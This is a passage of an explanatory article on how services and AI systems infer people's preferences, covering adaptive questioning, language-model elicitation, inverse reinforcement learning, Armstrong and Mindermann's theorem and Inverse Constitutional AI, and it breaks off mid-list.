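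Practical gains so far are modest. In one test on real data, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues had their models predict which of two items a person preferred, given that person's ranking of four others. On one set of sushi rankings, the model trained on choices among three items was right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the logit model. On jokes and films it was no better than logit.

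Correlations mattered more when the researchers used the models to design a menu of two kinds of sushi. The logit model produced a menu of fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, the two most popular kinds. The model with correlations produced a menu of sea urchin and ordinary tuna, because people who dislike tuna tend to like sea urchin. More people found their favourite on the second menu.

People also decided more slowly on longer lists than on pairs in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), although the time per item did not differ significantly.

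### Letting a language model ask the questions

Calculating information gain requires a list of attributes, and the service may not have thought of the ones that matter. A language model can instead ask about whatever seems relevant. Li and colleagues call this *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. In their study, which they published in its final form in 2025, GPT-4 read the conversation so far and produced the next question, using one of three formats:

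- an invented example to judge, such as an article on yoga and mental health
- a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person enjoys articles about health
- an open question, such as what hobbies the person has and why

Participants answered questions for up to five minutes and then judged a fixed set of test cases. Some said which of 16 articles they would read. Others judged whether stealing a loaf of bread was acceptable in 28 situations, or whether 54 strings looked like valid email addresses. GPT-4 read each transcript and estimated the probability that the participant would answer yes to each test case. The researchers measured the probability it gave to the participant's actual answers, and how quickly that probability rose over the five minutes.

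The researchers compared GATE with asking people to describe their preferences in a paragraph. For articles, they also had people label real examples, which the software picked either at random or from 15 groups of similar articles. GATE's open questions did significantly better than all three alternatives for articles, and better than written paragraphs for email addresses. For moral judgements, they did about as well as written paragraphs.

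The email result is weaker than it looks because the written paragraphs were easy to beat. They made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than giving it no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". Only the invented examples led to significantly better predictions than no information. GATE's advantage was also harder to establish when the researchers measured how well the predictions separated yes from no. Each method had only 19 to 31 participants per task.

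A language model that chooses its own questions can also get stuck on one topic. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Mixtral, an open model, one participant mentioned liking post-apocalyptic fiction, and Mixtral asked more than ten further questions about it. When the participant asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral asked how running might help in an emergency.

In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) combined a language model with information-gain calculations. GPT-4 named ten features of news articles. The software considered many possible sets of weights on those features and used the Bradley–Terry model to select the pair of article descriptions with the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 put the comparison into words, and after each answer the software raised the probability of the weights that fitted it.

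About 40 people tried each version. The calculated pairs worked better than pairs that GPT-4 chose. People specified their preferences significantly less well when they saw only lists of features and had to interpret them. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions did much better than either kind of pair. Calculated pairs with predictions from the fitted weights gave the best result overall. But the fitted model could not use answers to open questions, so the experiment does not show that pairs are inherently better than open questions.

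Language models also propose possibilities that contradict earlier answers. Choudhury and colleagues found that even strong models of the time did this, and more often as the conversation grew longer. Their system has the model list possibilities, discards those that conflict with the conversation, and asks the question with the highest expected information gain. In games of 20 Questions, it raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over prompting the model directly. It also improved film recommendations.

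These calculations are expensive to run, so Hartmann and colleagues trained a model to ask informative questions directly. The training more than doubled a small model's success rate at 20 Questions, at less than a twenty-fifth of the running cost of Choudhury and colleagues' method. The skill carried over to a medical diagnosis test that was not part of the training. But 20 Questions has a definite answer that stays fixed throughout the game, while a person's preferences may be less settled.

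Some of the newer results come from simulated people. Tiwari (2026), in *GUIDE*, reports better investment recommendations after a few questions, but language models and software played the investors. Simulations can make open questions in particular look better than they are. *ProCompNav* (2026), a study of a navigation system that asks people what they are looking for, tested open and yes-or-no questions on real users. Of the Korean answers to open questions, 89.1 per cent were three words or shorter, whereas simulated users gave long answers. All 20 participants preferred yes-or-no questions, which they answered in a median of 2.7 seconds, compared with 9.3 seconds for open ones. Describing an object is simpler than describing one's preferences, so this does not overturn the results for articles.

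### When adaptive questions mislead

The service assigned a 99 per cent probability to the flat-hunter wanting a short commute, but it assumed that one of its two criteria was right. Suppose she actually wants to be near the cafés around her office. She picks the closer flat twice, and the service reaches the same 0.99. It calculates that another such pair would yield only 0.03 bits of information, so it moves on to other questions and never finds the mistake.

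A change of mind also causes trouble. If she used to want a short commute but now wants quiet, picking the quieter flat twice only brings the probabilities back to 0.50. She has to pick it twice more before the service is 99 per cent sure of her new criterion.

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tests how much these problems matter for moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. People may work out their views on such choices as they answer. In one kidney study the paper cites, people departed from their usual answer to some repeated pairs 10 to 18 per cent of the time.

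The researchers simulated people who answered up to 50 pairwise questions, and fitted a weighted sum to the answers. They compared random pairs with two adaptive methods. One method selected the pair with the highest expected information gain, and the other selected the pair closest to a tie under the current best-fitting weights.

While the simulated person's weights stayed the same, both adaptive methods predicted new choices more accurately than asking about random pairs did. After the weights changed, the information-gain method with five attributes overtook random pairs within about 20 further questions, even when the new weights were entirely different. With ten attributes and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both adaptive methods, which had chosen their earlier questions to refine the old weights, often did no better than random pairs and sometimes did worse.

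The adaptive methods also lost much of their advantage when the model was wrong. Some simulated people followed if-then rules, which a weighted sum cannot represent. For them, adaptive questions were no better than random ones when there were few attributes, and slightly better at most when there were many. The advantage also shrank as the simulated people used more attributes the software had no data on, like the flat-hunter's cafés. Adaptive questions still helped when choices depended on only a few interactions between attributes.

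Occasional mistakes did less harm. The information-gain method still did better than random pairs even with a lot of random error, while the method that chose near-ties lost its advantage. This would make sense if many of those near-ties are close for the person too, since her answers to them would be mostly chance. But when the weights varied from one question to the next, neither method was much better than random pairs.

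These were simulations, and the simulated people were simpler than real ones. Handa and colleagues found that calculated pairs worked with real readers, but they compared them with pairs chosen by GPT-4, not random pairs. Li and colleagues tried random, uncertainty-based and varied selections of articles on simulated readers and found little difference. There is still little evidence on how often adaptive questions beat random ones with real people.

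Keswani and colleagues suggest giving less weight to older answers if preferences may have shifted, and considering a wider range of decision rules if the weighted sum may be wrong. Either remedy requires some idea of what the problem is. A service could also include a few random pairs throughout and leave them out of the fitting. If its weights predict those choices much less accurately than the flat-hunter's consistency would allow, the model is probably missing something. Accuracy on the pairs the service selected is a poorer guide, because those pairs were chosen for being unusual.

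## Inferring goals from behaviour, and why behaviour fits many goals

The examples so far have treated each of the flat-hunter's choices separately, but people often act with later steps in mind. She might turn down a flat this month because she hopes for a better one next month. To infer her goals from a sequence of choices, an observer has to consider what she expected to happen as well as what she did.

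Inverse reinforcement learning deals with behaviour of this kind. It describes the world as a set of *states*, the situations a person can be in, and *actions*, the things she can do in each state. The observer knows how likely each action is to lead to each new state but does not know her reward function, and assumes that she is trying to raise the total reward over all the steps.

### A small example

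Suppose the flat-hunter is renting a room while she looks. The only flat on offer this month is far from her office, but she knows that one near the office will come up next month. She can take the far flat or wait. The far flat has a reward of 1, and another month in the room has a reward of −1. The near flat has a reward of 3 if she cares about a short commute, and 1 if she does not.

The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. Many models multiply rewards by a discount factor, γ, for each step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. Here γ is 1, so delay makes no difference. The usual *noisy-rational* model is

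P(a | s) ∝ exp(b × Q(s, a))

where b, like the scale of the weights in a choice model, says how consistently she picks the better action. With two actions, this is the logistic choice model applied to long-run values. The table uses b = 1.

| What she wants | Value of taking the far flat | Value of waiting | Probability that she waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short commute | 1 | −1 + 3 = 2 | 0.73 |
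| Any flat, near or far | 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0.27 |

If the observer starts out thinking the two equally likely and she waits, the probability that she wants a short commute rises to 0.73/(0.73 + 0.27), or 0.73. If she faces the same decision a year later and waits again, the probability rises to 0.88.

Real problems have too many possible reward functions to list. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, handle this by sampling. Their program proposes a reward function and a value of b at random, and calculates how probable they make the observed actions. It switches to the new candidate if the actions are more probable than under the current one, and only some of the time if they are less probable. After many rounds, the share of rounds spent on each candidate approximates that candidate's probability. Because the program samples b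 as well as the reward function, it can allow for a person who chooses quite badly by her own standards. In their experiments, plans based on the inferred rewards served the observed agent's preferences better than its own behaviour had.

### Ambiguity that more observation can remove

Even if the flat-hunter is noisily rational, one decision fits many different preferences. Waiting would be just as likely if the near flat were worth 4 and a month in the room were worth -2, since the value of waiting would still be 2.

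Seeing her, or someone with the same preferences, in a different situation would help. Suppose the near flat is two months away. With the original rewards, waiting is now worth −2 + 3 = 1, the same as taking the far flat, so she waits with probability 0.50. With the alternative rewards, waiting is worth −4 + 4 = 0, so she waits with probability 0.27.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when watching more than one person is enough to recover the rewards they share. Watching one person leaves one number per state undetermined, because an observer can raise the reward at one step and lower it at the next without changing the best plan. Watching two people with the same rewards in different environments gives equations that link these numbers. The observer can then recover the rewards,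 up to a constant added to all of them, if and only if a matrix built from the two environments has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. Two people in one environment can also be enough if they discount the future differently.

The rewards stay ambiguous, no matter how many people are observed, if the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, including what anyone does. The weather and the stock market are typical examples. The results also assume that everyone observed acts optimally, apart from some deliberate variety in their actions. Without that assumption, a much worse ambiguity appears.

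### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

People make systematic mistakes, so their behaviour depends on both what they want and how they try to get it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether an observer can separate the two.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part a *planner*. This is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a *policy*, which specifies what the person does in every state. The planner contains all of her rationality, biases and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows π perfectly, so further observation cannot help and the only problem left is how to split π into p and R.

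They proved in one line that every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, choose the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. They also described specific pairs of planner and reward function that fit any behaviour, shown here for the flat-hunter.

| Explanation | What she wants | How she pursues it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect pursuit | To do exactly what she does (reward 1 for that action, 0 for any other) | Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
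| Perfect avoidance | Not to do what she does (reward −1 for that action, 0 for any other) | Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| No goal | Nothing (reward 0 everywhere) | Acts the same way whatever the rewards are |

Any sensible explanation of a person's choices can be turned into another that fits equally well by reversing both her goals and her skill at pursuing them. If a renter seems to want low rent and a short commute and to pursue them fairly well, her behaviour is also compatible with wanting high rent and a long commute and pursuing them disastrously.

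These explanations predict the same behaviour but imply very different ways to help her. An agent that accepted the reversed one would look for expensive flats far from her office. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result by Everitt and co-authors to measure how badly the agent could go wrong. For any plan the agent follows, there is a reward function under which that plan falls short of the best possible one by at least half the largest shortfall any plan could have. Her behaviour excludes no reward function, so the agent cannot rule that one out.

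### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we cannot reject such explanations here as a scientist normally would, by calling them contrived and preferring the simplest one that fits. They measure the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose we have a program for some compatible pair (p, R). By adding a short instruction, "apply p to R", we get a program for her policy. So

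K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a small constant

In the other direction, we can build each pair in the table from a program for her policy with another short instruction, such as "give reward 1 to whatever π does". So

K(pair in the table) ≤ K(π) + a small constant

Together, these show that no compatible pair can be much simpler than the ones in the table. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the sensible one because it only adds two minus signs.

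The constants are small only if the programming language can express these instructions briefly. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, but choosing that language would be assuming the answer. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count running time and found they do not solve the problem.

The result is weaker than it may sound, because a pair could be "close" to the simplest and still be far less probable. In the standard way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, so a gap of 20 bits is a factor of about a million. A preference for simplicity would favour the explanations in the table only if the sensible explanation is more complex than they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but present this as a conjecture. They point out that a full account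 of someone's biases would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for chocolate more than what she will pay for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour counts as irrational, so the account would contain information that is not in her policy. The conjecture is plausible, but it is hard to see how anyone could prove it without a definition of "sensible".

The theorem shows that to infer her preferences, the observer needs some assumption about how goals lead to behaviour, and that this assumption cannot come from the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative assumptions*. The theorem does not show that inferring preferences is impossible, and it does not limit prediction, since the observer in it already predicts everything she does.

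Asking a person what she wants does not avoid the problem. Her policy covers everything she would do, including how she would answer questions, so the observer still has to assume that her answers are related to her goals.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision might help identify their goal. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She might want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer could tell which from a record of her reasoning, but only if they already knew what each part of it stood for.

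### Which assumptions restore inference

The choice models described earlier already make assumptions of this kind. They require b to be positive, which excludes a person who avoids her own goals. They also build the reward from a few attributes, such as rent and commute, which excludes the explanation that "she wants to do exactly what she does", because a weighted sum of those attributes can't express that goal in general.

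Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, looked for weaker assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough to identify her goals, because she could be avoiding them in the same way every time. They therefore also assumed either that she is close to optimal, or that the observer knows what she wants in some tasks and can learn from those how she plans. They let the reward depend on where she is but not on what she does, which rules out rewarding an action simply because she took it.

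All of these can fail. People may have different biases in different tasks, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, and an observer may be wrong about what someone wants.

### Modelling impatience and false beliefs

Another approach is to write particular biases into the planner. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for impatience and mistaken beliefs. They divide the value of a reward that is d steps away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 after 31 days is worth 110/32, or about 3.4, and $100 after 30 days is worth 100/31, or about 3.2, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On day 30, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 only 55, so she takes the $100.

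Evans and colleagues distinguish people who foresee such reversals from those who do not. In their example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but knows that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If Alice did not foresee the temptation, her setting out for the café suggests that she prefers it to the doughnuts, but not strongly enough to resist them when she passes the shop.

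In another test, a person went to the doughnut shop twice and took the long way round to the café once. A model that did not allow for impatience inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. The model that allowed for impatience put the probability that she preferred the café at 0.59. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54 per cent also thought she preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the true split could easily be even. Agreement with human judges is also an indirect test, because nobody knows what a character in a diagram prefers.

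False beliefs can also explain a choice. Beth might have taken the long route because it passed a noodle shop that she did not know was closed. When Evans and colleagues did not tell people what the characters knew, people explained the routes more often by false beliefs or a plain preference than by temptation. In the flat example, the flat-hunter may not care about her commute but may wrongly expect rents to fall, which makes next month's flat worth 3 to her. She then waits with probability 0.73, the same as if she wanted a short commute. Her waiting fits both explanations equally well, but evidence of what she had read about rents might show which is right.

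A bias can even make preferences easier to infer if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person near a dangerous hole, with different rewards in two directions. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her move doesn't show which one she prefers. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals her preference.

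### Learning the biases, and assuming the wrong ones

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn them from data. They simulated 12 kinds of people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly, and others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident. Each kind also had a noisy version. A neural network learned to imitate how each kind planned, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards. They measured success as the share of the maximum possible reward that a perfect planner would collect if it relied on the inferred rewards.

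| How the researchers trained the network | Share of possible reward, average of all 12 kinds | Accuracy in predicting the perfect planner's moves |
|---|---|---|
| To imitate a perfect planner | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| To imitate a noisy-rational planner | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| On the person's behaviour in tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| To imitate a perfect planner, then on the person's behaviour | 86.4% | 63.6% |
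| On the person's behaviour alone | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row is a practical example of Armstrong and Mindermann's theoretical result. The version of the network with no assumption that people are roughly rational predicted behaviour best but recovered almost nothing about the rewards. A company that judged its system only by how well it predicted customers' behaviour would have chosen this version.

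The results also show how much reward can be lost by assuming the wrong planner. The researchers obtained only 8.5 per cent of the possible reward when they assumed perfect planning but the simulated person was noisy, compared with 73.9 per cent when they assumed noise but the person planned perfectly. If an observer has to guess, it seems safer to allow for some noise.

Systematic biases affected the results less than noise did. Shah and colleagues also replaced the network with an exact planning calculation that still assumed near-perfect planning. It obtained between 87.5 and 98.9 per cent with people who were biased but not noisy, better than the versions that learned the biases. The researchers suggest that an observer can identify the best square if a person eventually reaches it, even without understanding the route. But the exact calculation did badly with some noisy people, obtaining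 8.7 per cent with the noisy version of the perfect planner. These were simulations of simple tasks, and people's goals are rarely as easy to identify as a square on a grid.

A wrong assumption can also distort the size of an inferred preference. If the flat-hunter does not discount the future, her decision to wait suggests that the near flat is worth more than 2 to her, since −1 + 2 equals the value of the far flat. If she counts next month's rewards at half their value, the near flat must be worth more than 4. An observer who is wrong about her patience can therefore misjudge the near flat's value by a factor of two, and could not detect the error from this decision alone.

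### Decisions made under uncertainty

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that clear-cut decisions, where there is no doubt about what the person knew, can be the least informative about their preferences. If a traveller certainly does not have a dangerous disease, nobody would quarantine her, whether they cared more about freedom or public health. But if she has some of the symptoms, people who weigh the two differently may decide differently.

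Take a doctor in an emergency room who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one, c the cost of treating a patient who is not, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat a patient who is. Treating has an expected cost of (1 − q)c, and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c). Treating is at least as good when

(1 − q)c ≤ q(1 − c), which simplifies to q ≥ c

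The probability at which she starts treating patients reveals how she weighs a missed heart attack against an unnecessary treatment. If she treats patients with a 20 per cent chance of a heart attack but not those with a 10 per cent chance, her threshold c is between 0.1 and 0.2. A missed heart attack is then between four and nine times as bad to her as an unnecessary treatment. If every test were perfect, the probability q would always be 0 or 1, and any value of c would fit her decisions.

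Laidlaw and Russell proved that the number of decisions an observer needs is inversely proportional to the margin of error he will accept and to the frequency of cases near the doctor's threshold. Under some conditions, the method works even if the doctor ignores part of the evidence, as long as she makes the best use of the rest. This addresses the problem of irrational people, but only for certain kinds of irrationality. The method also assumes that both the observer and the doctor know how likely each condition is given the evidence. If she overestimates the risk of a heart attack, she will treat more patients, and the observer will overestimate how much she minds missing one.

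### What shoppers know and what they like

In 2024 Kleinberg and co-authors described a general form of this difficulty, which they called the *inversion problem*. A recommender system may learn to predict clicks, but its designers want to know what people like. People sometimes click without thinking, so the designers have to work back from the behaviour to a state of mind they cannot observe.

Suppose a website lists flats with their rents but gives the noise level only on each flat's page. Renters who do not open a page cannot respond to the noise level, so a standard choice model will estimate that noise matters little to them, even if they care about it. Abaluck, Compiani and Zhang (2026), in *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models*, counted 350 articles using such models in leading economics journals since 2015, and found that 90 per cent assumed fully informed consumers.

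One proposed method for recovering preferences from the choices of partly informed shoppers relies on the assumption that anyone who opens a flat's page also opens the page of every flat that looked more promising from the list. Suppose a renter opens the quietest flat's page. If another flat would suit her better overall, its advantage cannot be quiet, so it must have looked better from the list, and she has opened its page too. Everyone who opens the quietest flat's page therefore chooses the flat that suits her best, as if she had known everything.

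These are also the only renters who respond if the quietest flat becomes a little quieter. Their response lets the analyst isolate informed choices without knowing who opened which page. The analyst then measures how much that response changes when a rival flat's noise level changes, and when its rent changes. In symbols, if s₁ is the share of renters who choose the quietest flat, z is noise and x is rent,

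weight on noise / weight on rent = (∂²s₁/∂z₁∂zⱼ) / (∂²s₁/∂z₁∂xⱼ)

where j is the rival flat. As Chicago Booth Review's *How to Decipher What Online Shoppers Value* explained in October 2026, some shoppers look at many products at once, while others examine one at a time and buy the first that meets their needs. The method does not require the analyst to know which they do.

Abaluck and colleagues tested the method on 196 people who each made 20 choices among three e-books. Every book had a visible price and a random discount of up to $10. In five of the choices people saw the discounts, and in the other fifteen they had to pay between 10 and 50 cents to reveal each one. A dollar of discount should matter as much as a dollar of price, so the ratio of the weights people give them should be 1. When people could see the discounts, the ratio was 1.09. When they had to pay to see them, a standard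 model estimated it at 0.67. The new method, using only the choices with hidden discounts, estimated it at 1.19, which was statistically consistent with 1.09. It also predicted that full information would save people 71 cents per choice through larger discounts, and the actual figure was 64 cents.

The estimate is somewhat fragile. The researchers calculated it as the ratio of two averages, as they had planned. The average of the ratios, which is equivalent in theory, gave 0.73, but they had found in simulations that this second method tends to be biased in small samples.

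They then applied the method to hotel bookings by 54,648 Expedia users. The search results showed price, stars and review scores, but users had to click to learn about a hotel's location. Of these four attributes, only location had a standard estimate that was clearly too low. The researchers estimated that showing location in the search results would be worth $2.20 per booking to travellers.

The method needs a lot of data, and its main version assumes that people share the same weights. Even the extended version requires everyone to agree on whether the hidden attribute is good or bad. The method is therefore suited to learning about a whole market, and would not reveal how much one flat-hunter cares about noise. To learn that, a service could show her the noise levels before she chooses.

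### How people infer each other's preferences

People constantly infer each other's preferences, and they often agree on what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to these inferences too, so people must share assumptions about how goals lead to behaviour. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) tested whether people infer preferences as if they were inverting a model of how people choose.

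If Alice orders the only lunch box with an aubergine sandwich, she probably likes aubergine. If it is also the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie. Bayesian inference with the conditional logit model captures this. Suppose each sweet is worth 2 to Alice with probability 0.4, and 1 otherwise. If she picks sweet X over sweet A, the probability that X is worth 2 to her rises to 0.51, and if she picks X over both A and B, it rises to 0.56. But if she picks a bag containing X and A over a bag containing only B, it rises to just 0.45, because she may have wanted A or more sweets.

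Jern and colleagues asked 85 students to rank 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for X. About half the students saw choices among bags of sweets. The others saw choices among sets of electric shocks and judged how well the person tolerated shock X. For sweets, the correlation between the model's ranking and the students' average ranking was 0.98. A rule that considered only how probable the choice would be if the person liked X best had a correlation of −0.51, so the students were taking other explanations into account.

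For shocks, the correlation was 0.90, and individual students were less consistent. A rule based on a single feature of the choice, such as the number of shocks chosen, fitted the rankings of 21 of the 39 students in the analysis better than the model did. People may therefore use cruder methods when all the options are unpleasant.

In another experiment, 30 people treated a repeated choice as stronger evidence of someone's preference than a single choice. This makes sense only if they thought the person might sometimes choose something she liked less. A perfectly consistent person would make the same choice every time, so the repetition would add no information. In this respect, people's assumptions resemble the noisy-rational model.

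The experiments show how people reason but can't show how often they are right, because the choosers were hypothetical and had no real preferences. The students also had no reason to think that one sweet was more popular than another. In everyday life, people start with expectations about what others like, which may come partly from their own tastes. Jern and colleagues cite a study by Orhun and Urminsky in which people's own attitudes to political candidates influenced their guesses about other voters' attitudes, even when those voters had chosen differently.

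## Proposing candidate criteria in words and testing them

Most methods described so far start from a list of attributes, which may leave out something the flat-hunter cares about. A service could instead look for criteria in the options, put them into words, and check each one against her choices. Psychologists in the 1950s were already interviewing people to draw out their criteria from examples.

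### The repertory grid

In 1955 the psychologist George Kelly published a method for discovering the terms in which a client thinks about other people. According to Science-Education-Research's *Construct repertory test (The method of triads)*, the client first named 20 or 30 people who fitted given roles, such as a teacher they disliked or a neighbour they found hard to understand. Kelly then picked three of the names and asked for an important way in which two of them were alike and differed from the third. In an example from the George Kelly Society, someone compares themselves with their parents and answers that they and their mother are very trusting of people, unlike their father.

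Kelly asked about people in groups of three because he thought a concept is useful only if the person using it also has in mind something it excludes. Each answer therefore has two ends, such as "tense" and "relaxed", which Kelly together called a construct. The interviewer repeats the question with other groups of three until the client has nothing new to say. The client then rates every person on every construct, and the ratings form the grid.

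The method also works for products. In *Mothers' Perceptions of Toddler Beverages*, mothers looked at pictures of three drinks at a time and said which one was different and why. They could give each reason only once. After up to 12 groups of three, they rated all 13 drinks from 1 to 5 on each distinction they had drawn, such as whether a drink was milk-based. In *Construing motherhood across generations in Taiwan's social transition* (2026), mothers answered almost the same question about themselves and their relatives. Gaines and Shaw describe in *Personal Construct Psychology and the Cognitive Revolution* how artificial intelligence researchers also used the grid to draw out experts' knowledge for programs that imitated the experts' decisions.

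If the service showed the flat-hunter three flats, she might say that two have kitchens big enough to eat in and the third does not. But she may notice kitchens without caring about them, so the service can't yet assume that this distinction is one of her criteria. Once she has rated the flats on this distinction, the service can treat it as an attribute and estimate its weight from her choices.

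### Inverse Constitutional AI

A language model can propose criteria without an interview, by reading a person's choices. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, developed a method for this. Its name comes from constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge which of two responses is better. Findeis and colleagues start from the judgements and look for the list. They want the list c, of at most n principles, that maximises

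agreement(the original choices, the choices a language model makes when it follows c)

where agreement is the percentage of choices that match. Nobody can search through every possible list of sentences, so the method approximates the best one in five steps.

1. A language model sees one choice at a time and proposes several reasons for it.
2. Software groups reasons with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one reason from each group, at random.
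4. A language model applies each remaining reason to every pair of options, and answers that it favours the first, favours the second, or is not relevant.
5. The software discards reasons that do not help to reproduce the choices, and by default those relevant to less than 10 per cent of pairs. It ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keeps the top few.

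In the flat-hunter's first three pairs, every flat cost less than £1,400, and she picked the closer, more expensive one each time. In the fourth, she picked a £1,200 flat over a closer one at £1,500. Suppose the listings also show that the closer flats in the first and fourth pairs have balconies.

For the first choice, the model might propose "choose the flat closer to work" and "choose the flat with a balcony". For the second and third, it might propose "choose the shorter journey" and "choose the flat that saves travelling time". For the last, it might propose "choose the cheaper flat" and "avoid anything above £1,400". The software merges the three criteria about travel into one, which leaves four to test.

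| Candidate criterion | Choice 1 | Choice 2 | Choice 3 | Choice 4 | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the shorter commute | Right | Right | Right | Wrong | 2 |
| Avoid anything above £1,400 | Not relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant | Right | 1 |
| Choose the flat with a balcony | Right | Not relevant | Not relevant | Wrong | 0 |
| Choose the cheaper flat | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right | −2 |

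With room for two criteria, the method keeps the commute and the £1,400 ceiling.

The ranking combines two quantities. *Coverage* is the share of pairs to which a criterion applies, and *accuracy* is the share of those pairs in which it favours the option the person chose. The commute has a coverage of 100 per cent and an accuracy of 75 per cent. The ceiling has a coverage of 25 per cent and an accuracy of 100 per cent, but that accuracy rests on a single choice. As a share of all pairs,

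right minus wrong = coverage × (2 × accuracy − 1)

so a criterion that is only slightly better than guessing can rank high if it applies almost everywhere. Findeis and colleagues tested some candidates on 5,115 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. "Select the response that is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" had an accuracy of 57.1 per cent and a coverage of 97.1 per cent, which gives a score of 14 per cent. Preferring numbered lists was more accurate, at 62.3 per cent, but had a coverage of only 45.5 per cent, which gives 11 per cent. Few visitors would say that they want an overly long answer, and Findeis and colleagues stress that their method cannot show which principles people actually used.

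Testing criteria one at a time can also discard one that matters. "Choose the cheaper flat" scores −2, yet in the weighted sum that fitted all four choices, higher rent lowered a flat's score. The test records only which flat a criterion favours, so a £50 saving counts the same as a £500 one.

### How well the lists reproduce choices

Findeis and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon to raspberry ice cream. The lists often closely matched the rules, and a language model that followed them reproduced the choices better than one without a list.

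Human choices were a harder test, because a language model can often guess them without a list of criteria. On AlpacaEval, a collection of human comparisons of AI responses, GPT-4o did about as well when Findeis and colleagues asked it for the best response as when it followed a list, so its agreement with people did not show that the list added anything. The researchers then reversed every choice and ran the method again. With a list drawn from 65 reversed choices, GPT-4o matched 66 per cent of a separate set of 65, compared with 27 per cent when it picked the response it thought best, showing that the list carried information. But GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, did no better than chance with the same lists, so the result also depends on the model using the list.

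Steps 4 and 5, the testing and filtering, mattered most. When Findeis and colleagues skipped them, agreement fell on all four datasets they tried, and it was no better than chance on the two where the choices conflicted with the model's own preferences. A language model's first explanations of a set of choices are evidently unreliable until someone has tested them.

There is little evidence on individuals. Findeis and colleagues wrote a list of three principles for each of two Chatbot Arena visitors, who had made 9 and 12 choices. Each list helped reproduce the choices of the visitor it was written for but did not work well on the other visitor's choices. However, they had too few choices to set any aside for testing, so they tested each list on the same choices they had used to produce it.

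### Why a list is not yet a decision rule

The flat-hunter's two criteria conflict on her fourth choice. The commute favours the £1,500 flat, and the ceiling favours the £1,200 one. Giving each criterion one vote produces a tie. Following the more accurate criterion, the ceiling, predicts her choice correctly, while following the one with the higher score in the table, the commute, predicts it wrongly. All three procedures are reasonable, and the list of criteria gives no reason to prefer one. It also doesn't settle whether she would pay £1,450 to avoid an hour's commute.

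Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, measured how much this matters. They divide the work among three roles. The *discoverer* is a language model that proposes criteria. The *annotator* is a model that labels, for each pair, which option a criterion favours or whether it applies at all. The *executor* turns the criteria into one choice, and so supplies the decision rule. In Inverse Constitutional AI, the executor is usually a language model that reads the whole list and picks an option. It can decide which criteria matter, settle conflicts and fill gaps by its own preferences, without anyone being able to see how it does so.

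The researchers compared this language model judge with executors that anyone can inspect. The simplest is a majority vote among the criteria that apply. In a priority vote, the most accurate applicable criterion decides. They also trained decision trees, which apply a sequence of tests to the votes. The choices came from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, a dataset in which a varied group of people talk with chatbots, often about contentious subjects. The figures below are averages over the 18 combinations of three datasets and six language models.

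They also tested a refined way of finding criteria, called ICAI+, which works as follows:

1. Set aside 100 choices from the training data, and have a language model propose candidate criteria.
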